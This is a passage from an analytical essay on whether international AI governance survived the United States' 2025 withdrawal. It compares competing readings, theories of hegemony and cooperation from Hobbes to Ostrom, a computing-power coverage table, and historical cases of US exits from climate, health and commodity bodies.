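The fullest defense of duplication and resilience is the Brookings article on network architecture, which Cameron Kerry and three co-authors published on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take many routes between two points and usually get around a failure on one of them. They therefore see some duplication as useful. It gives governments natural experiments, in which some schemes fail and others do better than expected.

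Their main example is a series of handovers that began in the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group's digital ministers study AI. The ministers gave the project to the OECD, whose 2019 principles spread to 44 countries and then to the G20. In 2023 Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima Process, and about fifty other governments later joined a group supporting the resulting code of conduct. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report on how they follow the code. Different bodies took up the work at each stage, and none controlled the whole. But the code built on promises that the White House had obtained from the major developers, so the United States brought the companies in.

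Kerry and his co-authors also discuss ICANN, which manages internet domain names. An American agency originally appointed its board. When the United States gave up its connection, the participants agreed on a new arrangement that made the board answerable to them. This is the closest precedent for absorption, because the function continued after a dominant government withdrew. But the US government wanted that handover to succeed. Internet companies also have a strong interest in keeping domain names consistent so that people can find their websites, whereas a frontier developer may well gain from the disappearance of a test that its model could fail.

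None of this is a claim that the network absorbed the American withdrawal. The Brookings paper was written three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order and does not discuss the reversal. It even makes an exception for military AI, where it argues that no broad consensus is possible unless the United States and China agree. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) repeats the argument a year later, drawing support from Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water management, and predicts that distributed governance will remain the main way of coordinating AI policy. That is a judgment about which form of governance suits AI, not about how well that form performed in 2025.

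The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further in accepting a world without common rules. The essay presents 2025 as the year in which global AI governance stopped being the goal, and it describes fragmentation as "not a failure". It focuses on how banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and city governments adopt AI, rather than on infrastructure such as chips and data centers. It predicts that the important rules will emerge where organizations use the technology. That is plausible, since a hospital can refuse to buy a system it does not trust, but a hospital cannot test an unreleased model for its ability to help someone make a weapon. The essay's acceptance of fragmentation also does not show that others kept global governance going.

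A Cambridge study comes closest to the idea of absorption. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarizes research led by Aleksei Turobov on 327 policy documents and press releases from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. The researchers conclude that different policy tools can serve the same purpose, which they call "functional equivalence". For example, Asia-Pacific countries let companies test AI systems under supervision, while the African Union works toward more representative data, and both are trying to make AI fair. The researchers also think power increasingly comes from hosting discussions, as when ASEAN brings the United States, China and India together on its own terms.

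If functional equivalence holds, a function can continue after its original provider is gone. The study cannot show that this happened after January 2025, because its documents date from 2015 to 2024. The United States is also a member of two of the four forums, APEC and the G20. Policy documents are better evidence of governments' aims than of their results, so the finding of equivalent outcomes goes further than the evidence supports.

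The argument from market access has more direct support, but it also has a serious opponent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that wanted to limit them to Europe would need a separate European model, and following the code everywhere is cheaper. Christoph argued in 2026 that companies can sell one model worldwide and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. European data-protection law spread because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere, but paperwork requirements do not spread in this way.

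The two disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general. Christoph accepts that rules for the most capable models may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and that European requirements could then shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough. The premise about market access is therefore strongest for these models, where it matters most, but it depends on what the European rules require and when the EU specifies them.

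The last premise, that the remaining members kept the work going, has the fewest defenders. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025) reported from New York in September that other countries were continuing "with or without the U.S." Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke at a meeting on "red lines" for AI during the UN General Assembly, but no American official did. Yet Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group that organized the meeting, told Axios he wanted faster progress toward global governance "with full U.S. support". He evidently did not think others could easily replace that support.

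Jovan Kurbalija comes closest to explicitly claiming absorption. In January 2026 the United States left dozens of international organizations and initiatives. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* summarizes his argument that this did little damage to digital governance, mainly because Washington stayed in the bodies that mattered most, including the International Telecommunication Union and the organizations that write technical standards. It left two smaller groups, on internet freedom and cybersecurity training, which had little institutional power. Kurbalija was less confident about UN bodies concerned with trade and development, where he thought American disengagement could slow work and reduce resources. He is therefore describing a system that kept its most important member in its most important bodies, and he expected some damage where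 the United States did withdraw.

### The network lost its power to restrain

The pessimistic case also has four premises:

1. The bodies and meetings survived, but their survival does not by itself restrain anyone.
2. Only the United States could discipline the companies that mattered, because they trained their models on its territory.
3. The American exit gave other governments a reason, or an excuse, to relax their own rules.
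4. Frontier developers therefore came under less pressure from every side.

*From Global Governance to Nationalism* (Bazoobandi, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2025), published by the Hamburg research institute GIGA, makes an early version of this case. It describes the Paris summit as a turning point at which Britain and the United States stopped leading the discussion of AI safety and turned inward. By the estimate it uses, the two countries account for about 40 percent of global AI funding, so their refusal to sign "severely undermines efforts towards global AI governance". The paper predicts that countries with permissive rules will attract more business, at a higher risk of misuse, and that China will gain influence in any vacuum the United States leaves.

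The GIGA paper describes institutions that lost purpose and ambition but did not collapse. It notes that the OECD launched its reporting system for AI companies at the Paris summit. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives a similar account of the summits. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley led governments on several continents to set up safety institutes. Two years later, the British and American institutes had new names, and many attendees at the Paris summit thought it was closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

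Other critics also thought the American position gave others permission to change course. *So much for global governance of AI* (2025), published by the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech three days after the Paris summit, described "a trend toward defections from the collective effort to regulate AI safety". The Strategist's *Trump's AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads* (2025) described the refusal to sign as a strategic shift rather than a diplomatic snub, and warned that countries in the region could be caught between European, Chinese and American doctrines. The online magazine Bot Populi pointed to the order of speakers in Paris. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vice President Vance and promised to ease regulation and cut red tape, while still stressing safety.

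The order of speakers is weak evidence, since leaders' speeches are usually ready well before the day and a leader can promise to cut red tape without prompting from Washington. GIGA's account of Japan shows how hard it is to isolate American influence. GIGA says Japan moved from strengthening its rules toward a mixture of European regulation and the American model. It lists Trump's regulatory changes among the reasons, along with the worldwide race for AI and the difficulty of assessing whether advanced models are safe. It adds that the governing party's loss of its parliamentary majority in October 2024 made major legislation harder, and that loss came before Trump won the election. American policy may have been decisive, or it may have only added to the case for something the Japanese government already wanted.

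Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues more broadly that American withdrawals have undermined the existing institutions of international governance, citing climate agreements, human rights systems and the World Health Organization. These examples support the general idea that an American exit does harm, but the United States funded and joined those bodies in ways that had no close parallel in AI.

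The claim that only the United States could discipline frontier developers is the hardest to attribute to anyone. It resembles hegemonic stability theory but is narrower. The GIGA paper doesn't make this claim. It recommends that the EU keep its lead in AI governance and calls for thorough safety testing of frontier systems before they reach the market. That advice would be odd if Washington alone could constrain the companies.

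Good evidence nevertheless supports a weaker version, that other governments are badly placed to do it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several had set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none had the power to act on what they found. All of these governments have to deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

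Schwab and colleagues also summarize the views of Anton Leicht, who doubts that such countries can constrain frontier developers at all. He argues that repeated delays have weakened the EU AI Act, and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks other governments would do better to concentrate on how people use AI. This is close to the Council on Foreign Relations' position, but Leicht bases it on what he thinks governments cannot do.

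"Only the United States" is still too strong. Chesterman stresses that states have considerable power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, as well as over the companies based in them. The GIGA paper lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the places that restrict exports of advanced chips or the machines for making them. American developers need those products too. These governments have used their controls to slow China, and they have the means to do the same to OpenAI or Google, though politics makes that hard to imagine.

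A larger difficulty is that, before 2025, the United States had done little to constrain its AI developers beyond one mandatory survey and a draft reporting rule. The best reply is that companies respond to rules they expect as well as those already in force. Chesterman notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. Such a company has more reason to make and keep voluntary promises while a law still looks likely than after the government has said that none is coming. If the promises worked this way, the reversal could have reduced restraint considerably even though it abolished very few duties.

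### There was little to lose: the administration's case

The administration's own account denies that the United States abandoned anything of value:

1. Biden's order and the international bodies mostly added burdens that slowed American companies without making people much safer.
2. The dangers that most need the government's attention are threats to national security, and the administration kept the work on those.
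3. The United States rejected global regulation but went on cooperating where it saw a use for it, so it did not defect.

In Paris and New York, Vance and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the argument about burdens, and the July 2025 Action Plan contains the security testing program. Some of the surrounding policy also survived. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework before Biden signed his order, so revoking the order left the framework in effect. The agencies that oversee medicines, consumer finance, trade practices and health also kept issuing guidance on AI in their fields. Kurbalija's description of American policy as selective supports the claim about cooperation.

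The strongest independent support comes from writers who found continuity between administrations. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares Trump's first term, Biden's presidency and the start of Trump's second term, and finds the most continuity in three areas. All three administrations wanted American influence over international technical standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips, and were willing to talk to the Chinese government about a few critical issues. The chip controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the most notable change so far was in framing, because the new administration avoided the word "safety".

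*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) likewise describes the new conservative policy as "not necessarily against all guardrails". It quotes Kara Frederick, who became a special assistant to Trump, as saying that the "Wild West" had not worked out in other areas of technology.

The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) predicted in March that Trump's framework would probably resemble Biden's. Biden's order had built on Trump's first-term policy, and officials who talked about deregulation seemed to be targeting diversity rules, not engineering safety. The article also predicted that Elon Musk and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, would protect safety work. Musk had backed a six-month pause in training powerful models in 2023 and a strict California bill in 2024, but he left the government at the end of May.

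These judgments all came before Kratsios's speech to the Security Council in September 2025, and most came before the Action Plan too. Siddiqui and colleagues listed the US AI Safety Institute among the initiatives Trump had kept, and their paper appeared the same month Commerce renamed the institute. The renaming may have been mostly a matter of framing, but framing can affect what testers look for.

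Continuity is also stronger evidence about domestic policy than about cooperation. The Stimson article is optimistic about American safeguards, but it places the United States outside an emerging global consensus on AI safety that the EU and China both support. Export controls lasted through three administrations because each wanted an advantage over China, and a government can pursue that advantage without wanting to restrain its own companies. The administration's case therefore depends heavily on whether the security testing it kept was as thorough as the earlier testing, and on whether anyone acted when testers found a problem.

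### There was little to lose: the skeptics' case

The skeptics agree that the United States took little away, but they think this was because the network had so little to take:

1. Before 2025, the network consisted mostly of voluntary promises and broad principles that nobody could enforce.
2. A few companies made the important decisions about frontier models, and the network gave them little reason to decide differently.
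3. Governments were already turning from AI's risks to national advantage before Trump returned to office.
4. The American departure therefore removed very little restraint.

Chesterman supplies much of the evidence that international AI governance was weak. He cites a 2024 estimate from a UN body for which he was principal researcher. According to the estimate, only the seven G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries were party to none. When governments met at the UN that September to discuss global arrangements, he writes, there was no appetite for anything ambitious and very little money. The companies decided what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He thinks major changes in international institutions usually need a crisis, such as the First World War, which led to the League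 of Nations. A Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues discuss similarly argues that meaningful coordination on AI will be feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders.

Ball (2025) makes the domestic version of the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote in April 2025, soon before he joined the White House and helped to write the Action Plan, that AI was developing "with very few tailored governance mechanisms" in the United States and much of the world. He identified tort law, which lets people sue whoever has injured them, as the default way of governing frontier developers in America. Tort law comes mostly from the states and the courts, so a president cannot revoke it by executive order. But Ball thought it suited frontier AI badly, because only about half of the money that courts award reaches the victims, and because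 judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first real standards for it.

Ball uses the Bureau of Industry and Security as an example of how Congress can support a task and still fail to fund it adequately. Export controls on chips had backing from both parties, yet the bureau that enforced them was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. It would also have collected and assessed the reports that Biden wanted from frontier developers. Even if Trump had kept Biden's order, the bureau might have struggled to make good use of those reports.

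*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers a different reason for skepticism. It separates the commercial use of AI, where standards bodies, company ethics boards and the EU AI Act overlap as the regime-complex idea suggests, from the strategic development of the most powerful systems. It argues that rivalry between states governs strategic development, through American export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency, and that better-designed institutions will not change this. On this account, the network could have absorbed the loss of the United States in commercial AI and had no role at the frontier to lose. This division is too neat, because by 2024 government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing frontier models by agreement with their developers, which was neither ordinary commercial regulation nor strategic rivalry.

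An article from the Internet Governance Project combines parts of two readings. Like the pessimists, the Project saw the United States setting off a wave of defections. But it considered the effort governments were abandoning a short-lived product of "the AI panic of 2023", and it welcomed the more relaxed mood in Washington. It also reported signs from before the election that governments had begun to treat AI as something they must race to control. If so, some of the change in 2025 would have come anyway.

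Roberts and colleagues called the network a weak regime complex in 2024, before the reversal, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies the same phrase to international coordination in March 2026. The unchanged description fits the skeptics' case, although it may only show that scholars repeat a convenient label.

The skeptics' case is more convincing about what the network of testing institutes had achieved than about what it might have become. The network was two months old when Trump took office, and the American reporting rule was still a draft. A new institution with few results can still be very valuable if it is likely to grow. The skeptics and the administration also agree less than their shared conclusion suggests. The administration takes credit for keeping frontier testing because it thinks the testing is valuable. If it is, the 2024 arrangements had produced something whose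 loss would matter.

### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to six points of fact:

- Defenders of absorption need governments to have gone on testing frontier models as early and as thoroughly as in 2024, while the pessimists expect the institutes to have survived with less access or less influence.
- If other governments weakened or postponed their AI rules, the pessimists need American policy to have been a main cause, while the skeptics expect that domestic industry and economic worries would have produced much the same result.
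- Rules tied to foreign markets either changed the models that American companies built or changed only the documents that came with them.
- Absorption requires some other government or group of governments to have done the convening, drafting and paying that the United States stopped doing, whereas the pessimists expect a gap, or a new leader with different aims.
- The pessimists need frontier developers to have accepted real costs because of outside pressure in 2024 and fewer afterwards, while the skeptics expect to find little restraint in either period.
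- When Washington took a renewed interest in frontier testing in 2026, it was responding either to something the rest of the network had to offer or to events that would have moved it anyway.

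## Whether cooperation needs its strongest member

The claim that only the United States could discipline frontier developers is a recent version of the much older argument that agreements hold only when someone is strong enough to enforce them. Philosophers have debated that argument since the seventeenth century, and scholars of international relations since the 1970s. There is also a long record of what happened to other international bodies after the United States left them.

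### Promises without an enforcer

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live without a government. He thought reason would still recommend rules that would benefit everyone if everyone followed them, such as seeking peace and treating others as one would like to be treated. But pride, partiality and the desire for revenge push people to break them, and a person who keeps the rules when others don't is in danger. In the part titled *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes writes that people keep such rules when they want to and can do so safely.

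Promises are especially fragile because someone usually has to go first. If two enemies agree to disarm, whoever disarms first has no assurance that the other will follow, so both may keep their weapons even if they sincerely want the agreement. Hobbes reasoned this way when he wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". His solution was a sovereign powerful enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement, so that everyone else can safely keep it. An AI company faces the same problem when it would like every developer to spend an extra month testing new models, but releases its own immediately because it expects its rivals to do the same.

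Hobbes thought that rulers lived in permanent readiness for war with one another, but that their subjects could still work and trade within their borders. He did not propose a sovereign over states, so later writers who applied his argument to international relations had to find a substitute, and they chose the most powerful state.

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the best-known early case that cooperation needs its strongest member in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the depression of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country stabilized the world economy. Britain had done so before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which could, was unwilling. Stabilizing the economy meant keeping a market open for goods that other countries could not otherwise sell, lending abroad in bad times, and supplying cash in a banking panic. Every country benefits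 whether or not it pays, so most leave others to pay, but a very large economy gains enough from stability to pay for it alone.

Other scholars combined Kindleberger's leader, who mostly pays, and Hobbes's sovereign, who mostly punishes, into hegemonic stability theory. In this theory, a dominant state, or hegemon, sets up international institutions, pays much of their cost, and uses rewards or pressure to get other states to follow the rules. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) describes two kinds of damage when such a state leaves. The institution loses money, staff and political weight. It also loses legitimacy, because its most prominent member has publicly declared it not worth supporting, and governments that never liked the rules now have an excuse to ignore them.

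### Cooperation without a dominant state

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the standard reply to hegemonic stability theory. American economic dominance had been shrinking relative to Europe and Japan, and the theory implied that cooperation on trade and money would shrink with it. Keohane thought it could continue, because institutions remove some of the reasons governments have for breaking promises. Institutions show who is complying, and they make new agreements easier to negotiate because the forum and the basic rules already exist. They also bring the same governments together repeatedly, so a government that cheats today will find it harder to get what it wants next year.

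He accepted that a hegemon makes institutions easier to create, but he argued that maintaining an institution is easier than building one, so it can outlast the conditions that produced it. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that a small group of large states can share the hegemon's role, and that this arrangement may be fairer to other states.

Keohane explained why cooperation survives when its strongest member weakens but stays. In 2025 the United States was as strong in AI as it had ever been, and it chose to stop cooperating. His argument also works best for institutions that governments have put a lot of time and money into, and the network of testing institutes was still new.

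Elinor Ostrom answered Hobbes more directly. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without state policing or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers could easily check compliance because everyone knew how much hay their neighbors had. In the communities that lasted, the users generally wrote their own rules, appointed their own monitors, and punished first offenses lightly and repeated ones more severely.

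The communities Ostrom studied did punish people who broke the rules, but they set up the penalties themselves. She tested this kind of self-enforcement in the laboratory with James Walker and Roy Gardner, in a 1992 paper whose title, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, refers to Hobbes. Groups of students drew money from a shared resource that paid less if they overused it. Groups that could talk did much better than those that could not, and groups that could also choose their own system of fines earned close to the maximum. Fines without discussion achieved little, because players spent so much punishing one another.

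Cooperation was easier in her cases because the users expected to stay for a long time, could see what others were doing, and could keep outsiders away from the resource. A villager who rejected Törbel's rules would lose the pasture, but an AI developer whose government rejects international rules keeps its data centers, staff and models. In this respect the United States was like a villager who owns most of the pasture and would keep it after quitting the association.

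### An illustration: how much computing power would rules cover?

How much a coalition loses without the United States depends on whether its rules apply where companies develop models or where they sell them. The calculation below uses computing power to give a rough illustration of the difference. It does not estimate what any actual agreement covers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public data on about 500 large AI computing systems. It found that the United States had about 75 percent of total performance in early 2025 and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, leaving about 18 percent elsewhere. Because the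 two estimates use different methods, the lower figure does not show that the American share fell.

If rules apply where models are developed, a coalition covers the computing power on its members' territory. If they apply where models are sold, it also covers American developers that accept its rules in order to sell to its customers. In the second case, its coverage is *h* + *s* × *u*, where *h* is the coalition's share of computing power, *u* is the American share, and *s* is the fraction of American computing power that belongs to companies that comply. The table assumes that complying companies apply the rules to their models everywhere, and that developers in China follow the rules only if China joins.

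| Coalition | What the rules follow | Coverage using Pilz and colleagues | Coverage using Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country except China | Development | 85% | 90% |
| Every country except the US | Development | 25% | 28% |
| Every country except the US and China | Development | 10% | 18% |
| Every country except the US and China | Sales, with half of American computing power complying | 47.5% | 54% |
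| Every country except the US and China | Sales, with all American computing power complying | 85% | 90% |

Rules that apply where AI is developed would cover very little without the United States on either set of figures, even if China joins. Rules that apply where AI is sold could cover almost as much as before, but only if American companies comply. Without the United States or China, the coalition would need the compliance of companies with 53 percent of American computing power to reach half of the world's AI computing power, or 44 percent on the later figures.

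The coalition's main leverage over AI companies would be its customers. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output and China about a sixth. If AI sales were proportional to output, the remaining countries would account for more than half of the market, which few companies would readily give up. But Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so one company's refusal could noticeably reduce coverage. A company could also comply only in the version of its product that it sells abroad.

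The figures have serious limits. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, although they think the national shares are broadly representative. A system's location doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent computing power across borders. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese figures of this kind are lower bounds. If China's true share is larger, a coalition without the United States or China covers even less, so correcting the undercount would not help the case for development-based rules. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of risk, because companies use much of it to serve customers rather than to train new models.

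### What happened when the United States left other regimes

In 1997, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for rich countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for at least 55 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The American share was 36 percent, so without the United States, Russia alone could block the treaty. The other governments kept the support of Russia, Japan and Canada partly by giving them generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

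Membership in the Kyoto Protocol eventually reached 192, including the European Union, though Canada later left. The protocol did not depend on an American budget contribution, but it lost the country that most analysts had expected to buy the most emission credits. Countries with targets for 2008 to 2012 met them as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe during the 1990s. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined new targets, and global emissions kept rising. The agreement survived the American exit, but with weaker terms and a shrinking group of countries with obligations.

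The Paris climate agreement of 2015 did better. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, the exit took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. No other country left. Trump also stopped payments to the UN's Green Climate Fund after the United States had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion President Obama had pledged, and several European governments responded by doubling their own pledges. Heinkelmann-Wild notes that the remaining members deepened the agreement's provisions after the United States withdrew its support. They agreed on detailed rules for carrying it out in 2018, and the EU adopted a stricter 2030 target in 2020.

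In *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), an interview with his university, LMU Munich, Heinkelmann-Wild said that European governments still praised international institutions but had so far done less in practice to make up for Trump's second withdrawal than for his first. He blamed the rise of right-wing populism, the economic effects of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine, which had raised defense spending and made Europeans afraid of provoking the United States, which protects them. All three would also make European governments more cautious about confronting Washington over AI.

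UNESCO has the longest record of American departures. The United States announced its first exit in 1983, and Britain and Singapore soon followed. The United States returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and gave notice again in 2025. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes the 2003 return partly to UNESCO's budget cuts and hiring reforms, and partly to Bush's search for support over Iraq. The Biden administration rejoined in 2023 partly to keep China from setting global standards in America's absence.

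The United States once provided more than 20 percent of UNESCO's budget. It stopped paying in 2011, after the organization admitted Palestine, and ten years later Heinkelmann-Wild still described UNESCO as in a severe financial crisis. By December 2025 he thought it had adapted. According to the LMU interview, UNESCO had cut its dependence on American money to about 8 percent, so the latest exit would hurt much less. Members had also continued their work, including the recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO absorbed the loss, but doing so took more than a decade, which is a long time by the standards of AI.

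The World Health Organization (WHO) has had less time to adjust. Trump first announced an American exit in 2020, but Biden canceled it before it took effect. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a second exit, which took effect in January 2026. Argentina announced that it would leave too. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and reduced its staff, even though the remaining members agreed to raise their mandatory dues by 20 percent.

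In May 2025, while the United States was withdrawing from the World Health Organization, the remaining members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest in a 2026 paper that the withdrawal may have helped, because a binding treaty this broad might have been impossible with the United States involved. But governments had been negotiating since 2021 and had settled much of the text before Trump returned to office. They also postponed one of the hardest issues, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The treaty shows that members could finish an agreement without the United States, but it doesn't show that the withdrawal made the agreement possible.

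### Research on withdrawals

Famous cases like these four can mislead. A more systematic study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), covers 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, all formal bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. It counts an organization as dead if its membership falls below three, it closes its secretariat, or it holds no full meeting for ten years. It does not count mergers or replacements as deaths. By this definition, 136 of the organizations died.

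They then used a survival model, a method common in medical research, to estimate whether an organization was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its exit. The model controls for the organization's region, purpose, size and openness to new members, and for the two world wars. Exits by an average member made no detectable difference, even when several members left at once. An exit by a founding member raised the estimated risk of death about fivefold, but this estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 40 percent to nearly twentyfold.

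The paper concludes that exits by economically powerful members, by contrast, seem to help organizations survive, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than it looks. The estimated coefficient is about −37, which in this kind of model implies that the risk of death falls to practically zero. Estimates that extreme usually appear when no organization died in the relevant years, which leaves no deaths from which to estimate the effect. The raw counts are more informative. Of 51 organizations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five died. Only about 7 percent of all deaths, or roughly ten, followed an exit of any kind, which is too few to support fine distinctions between types of departing member.

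The paper also reports that the United States left twelve organizations between 1919 and 2011, that none of them collapsed, and that it later rejoined six. But the paper's table of cases includes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which had collapsed by 1990. The researchers attribute the collapse to the price of tin, probably correctly, but it still weakens the claim that none collapsed.

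Their example of members coming together after a powerful one leaves also looks different over a longer period. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganized, Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark offered extra money. The same researchers' 2026 paper reports that Britain left in 2012 and that eight other countries, including Denmark, followed over the next five years. The researchers still find that most exits prompt no others, but that exits by powerful states are more likely to do so.

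Heinkelmann-Wild studied a question closer to the one about AI. He collected 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an agreement or organization, and compared the ten years before with the ten years after. He also counted cases in which it stayed a member but cut off all funding, or signed a treaty but failed to ratify it. He classified an institution as resilient only if membership, commitment to its rules or budget, and the frequency of meetings all held steady or grew. About 65 percent met this standard, with formal organizations at 80 percent and agreements at 55 percent.

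He then tested which features made resilience more likely:

- Strong formal machinery, such as precise rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce, had the largest effect, at about 38 percentage points.
- Institutions concerned with human rights were about 28 points more likely to be resilient.
- Each additional powerful state among the members added about 2.5 points.
- Resilience was about 29 points less likely when the United States remained essential to solving the problem, or undermined the institution from outside.

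The last result calls for some caution because Heinkelmann-Wild used newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work to judge whether the United States was essential. Writers who have watched an institution decline may be more inclined to describe the absent Americans as essential, which would exaggerate the effect. The pattern is still useful for AI. UNESCO's recommendation has a large secretariat behind it and draws heavily on human rights. The network of testing institutes had little formal structure and no human rights mandate, and the models its members most needed to test were American. Its other founders included six G20 countries, which on these estimates would offset only about half the disadvantage of depending on the United States. Heinkelmann-Wild's later book, also called *After Exit*, puts more weight on whether other states are willing and able to lead.

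The historical record probably makes American exits look less harmful than they would be in AI. Washington tends to leave bodies it can do without, and the institutions that survived without the United States were often ones in which it had mattered less to begin with. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that only a handful of the 66 bodies on the US exit list of January 2026 were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the country belonged. It stayed in the World Bank and kept its veto in the UN Security Council. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, likewise describe the second Trump administration's record as mixed across issues and institutions rather than a simple rejection of international cooperation.

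The studies also measure survival rather than restraint, and even Heinkelmann-Wild's stricter test does not ask whether the problem got any better.

### Does a failure without the United States prove Hobbes right?

Even if the network did lose its power over developers after January 2025, that would not show that AI governance needs a sovereign, or even a hegemon, because the United States had not been acting as either. Hobbes's sovereign stands above the agreement and punishes those who break it. The United States was a party to the agreements, and it had not punished any government for neglecting the Bletchley declaration or any company for breaking its voluntary commitments. Losing its experts, its diplomatic support and its link to the developers would be closer to what Kindleberger described, a service that stops when nobody else steps in to provide it.

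A Hobbesian could reply that the departure proves Hobbes's point. The strongest member left with few consequences because nobody had the power to make it keep its commitments. This convincingly explains why the United States could leave, but it is much less useful as a remedy, since a body able to compel Washington would have to be stronger than Washington. The argument is also awkward for hegemonic stability theory, under which everyone should rely on the one member that nobody can prevent from leaving.

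A failure would fit Ostrom's account equally well. The network's members had built almost no monitoring or penalties of their own, so she would not have expected their promises to last under commercial pressure even if the United States had stayed. The outcome in 2025 therefore cannot settle whether AI needs a sovereign or better arrangements among equals. The other members' behavior toward one another is better evidence, because if they kept their promises after the United States left, the lack of an enforcer did not make the network weak. The first American exit from the Paris agreement is modest evidence that cooperation can last without an enforcer, since all the other members stayed though nobody could force them to.

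### Do the climate and health cases carry over?

The United States produces about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. When it leaves a climate agreement, the other members can still regulate the remaining seven-eighths on their own territory. Disease outbreaks can begin anywhere, and the WHO's other members can report them and vaccinate their own populations without American permission. But the United States has nearly three-quarters of AI computing power and most frontier developers. The survival of a climate or health body without the United States is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the AI network could restrain American companies.

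A closer parallel is the International Bauxite Association, which producers of aluminum ore founded in 1974 to coordinate their policies. Australia, which mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association lost money, market power and direction, and its members dissolved it within a few years. The tin council faced a similar problem when producers outside it sold so much tin that the members could not support the price. Both organizations tried to govern an industry while much of its production took place outside their membership.

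The parallel is not exact, because these organizations tried to serve producers at their customers' expense, so every buyer had a reason to welcome an outside supplier. Buyers of AI may want the safety tests an agreement requires, and so may some developers, if their rivals have to pass them too. The bauxite association was also short of money, and governments were losing faith in managed markets, so Australia's exit was not the only cause of its end. But the American share of AI computing power is more than twice Australia's share of bauxite, and an AI developer outside the rules can gain by moving faster while others wait.

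The climate and health cases are a better guide to the parts of the AI network that need dues, staff and meetings rather than access to developers' models. These parts include UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's scientific panel. Other governments could replace the American contribution to both for a small fraction of what they spend on defense.

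## Whether government testing of frontier models continued

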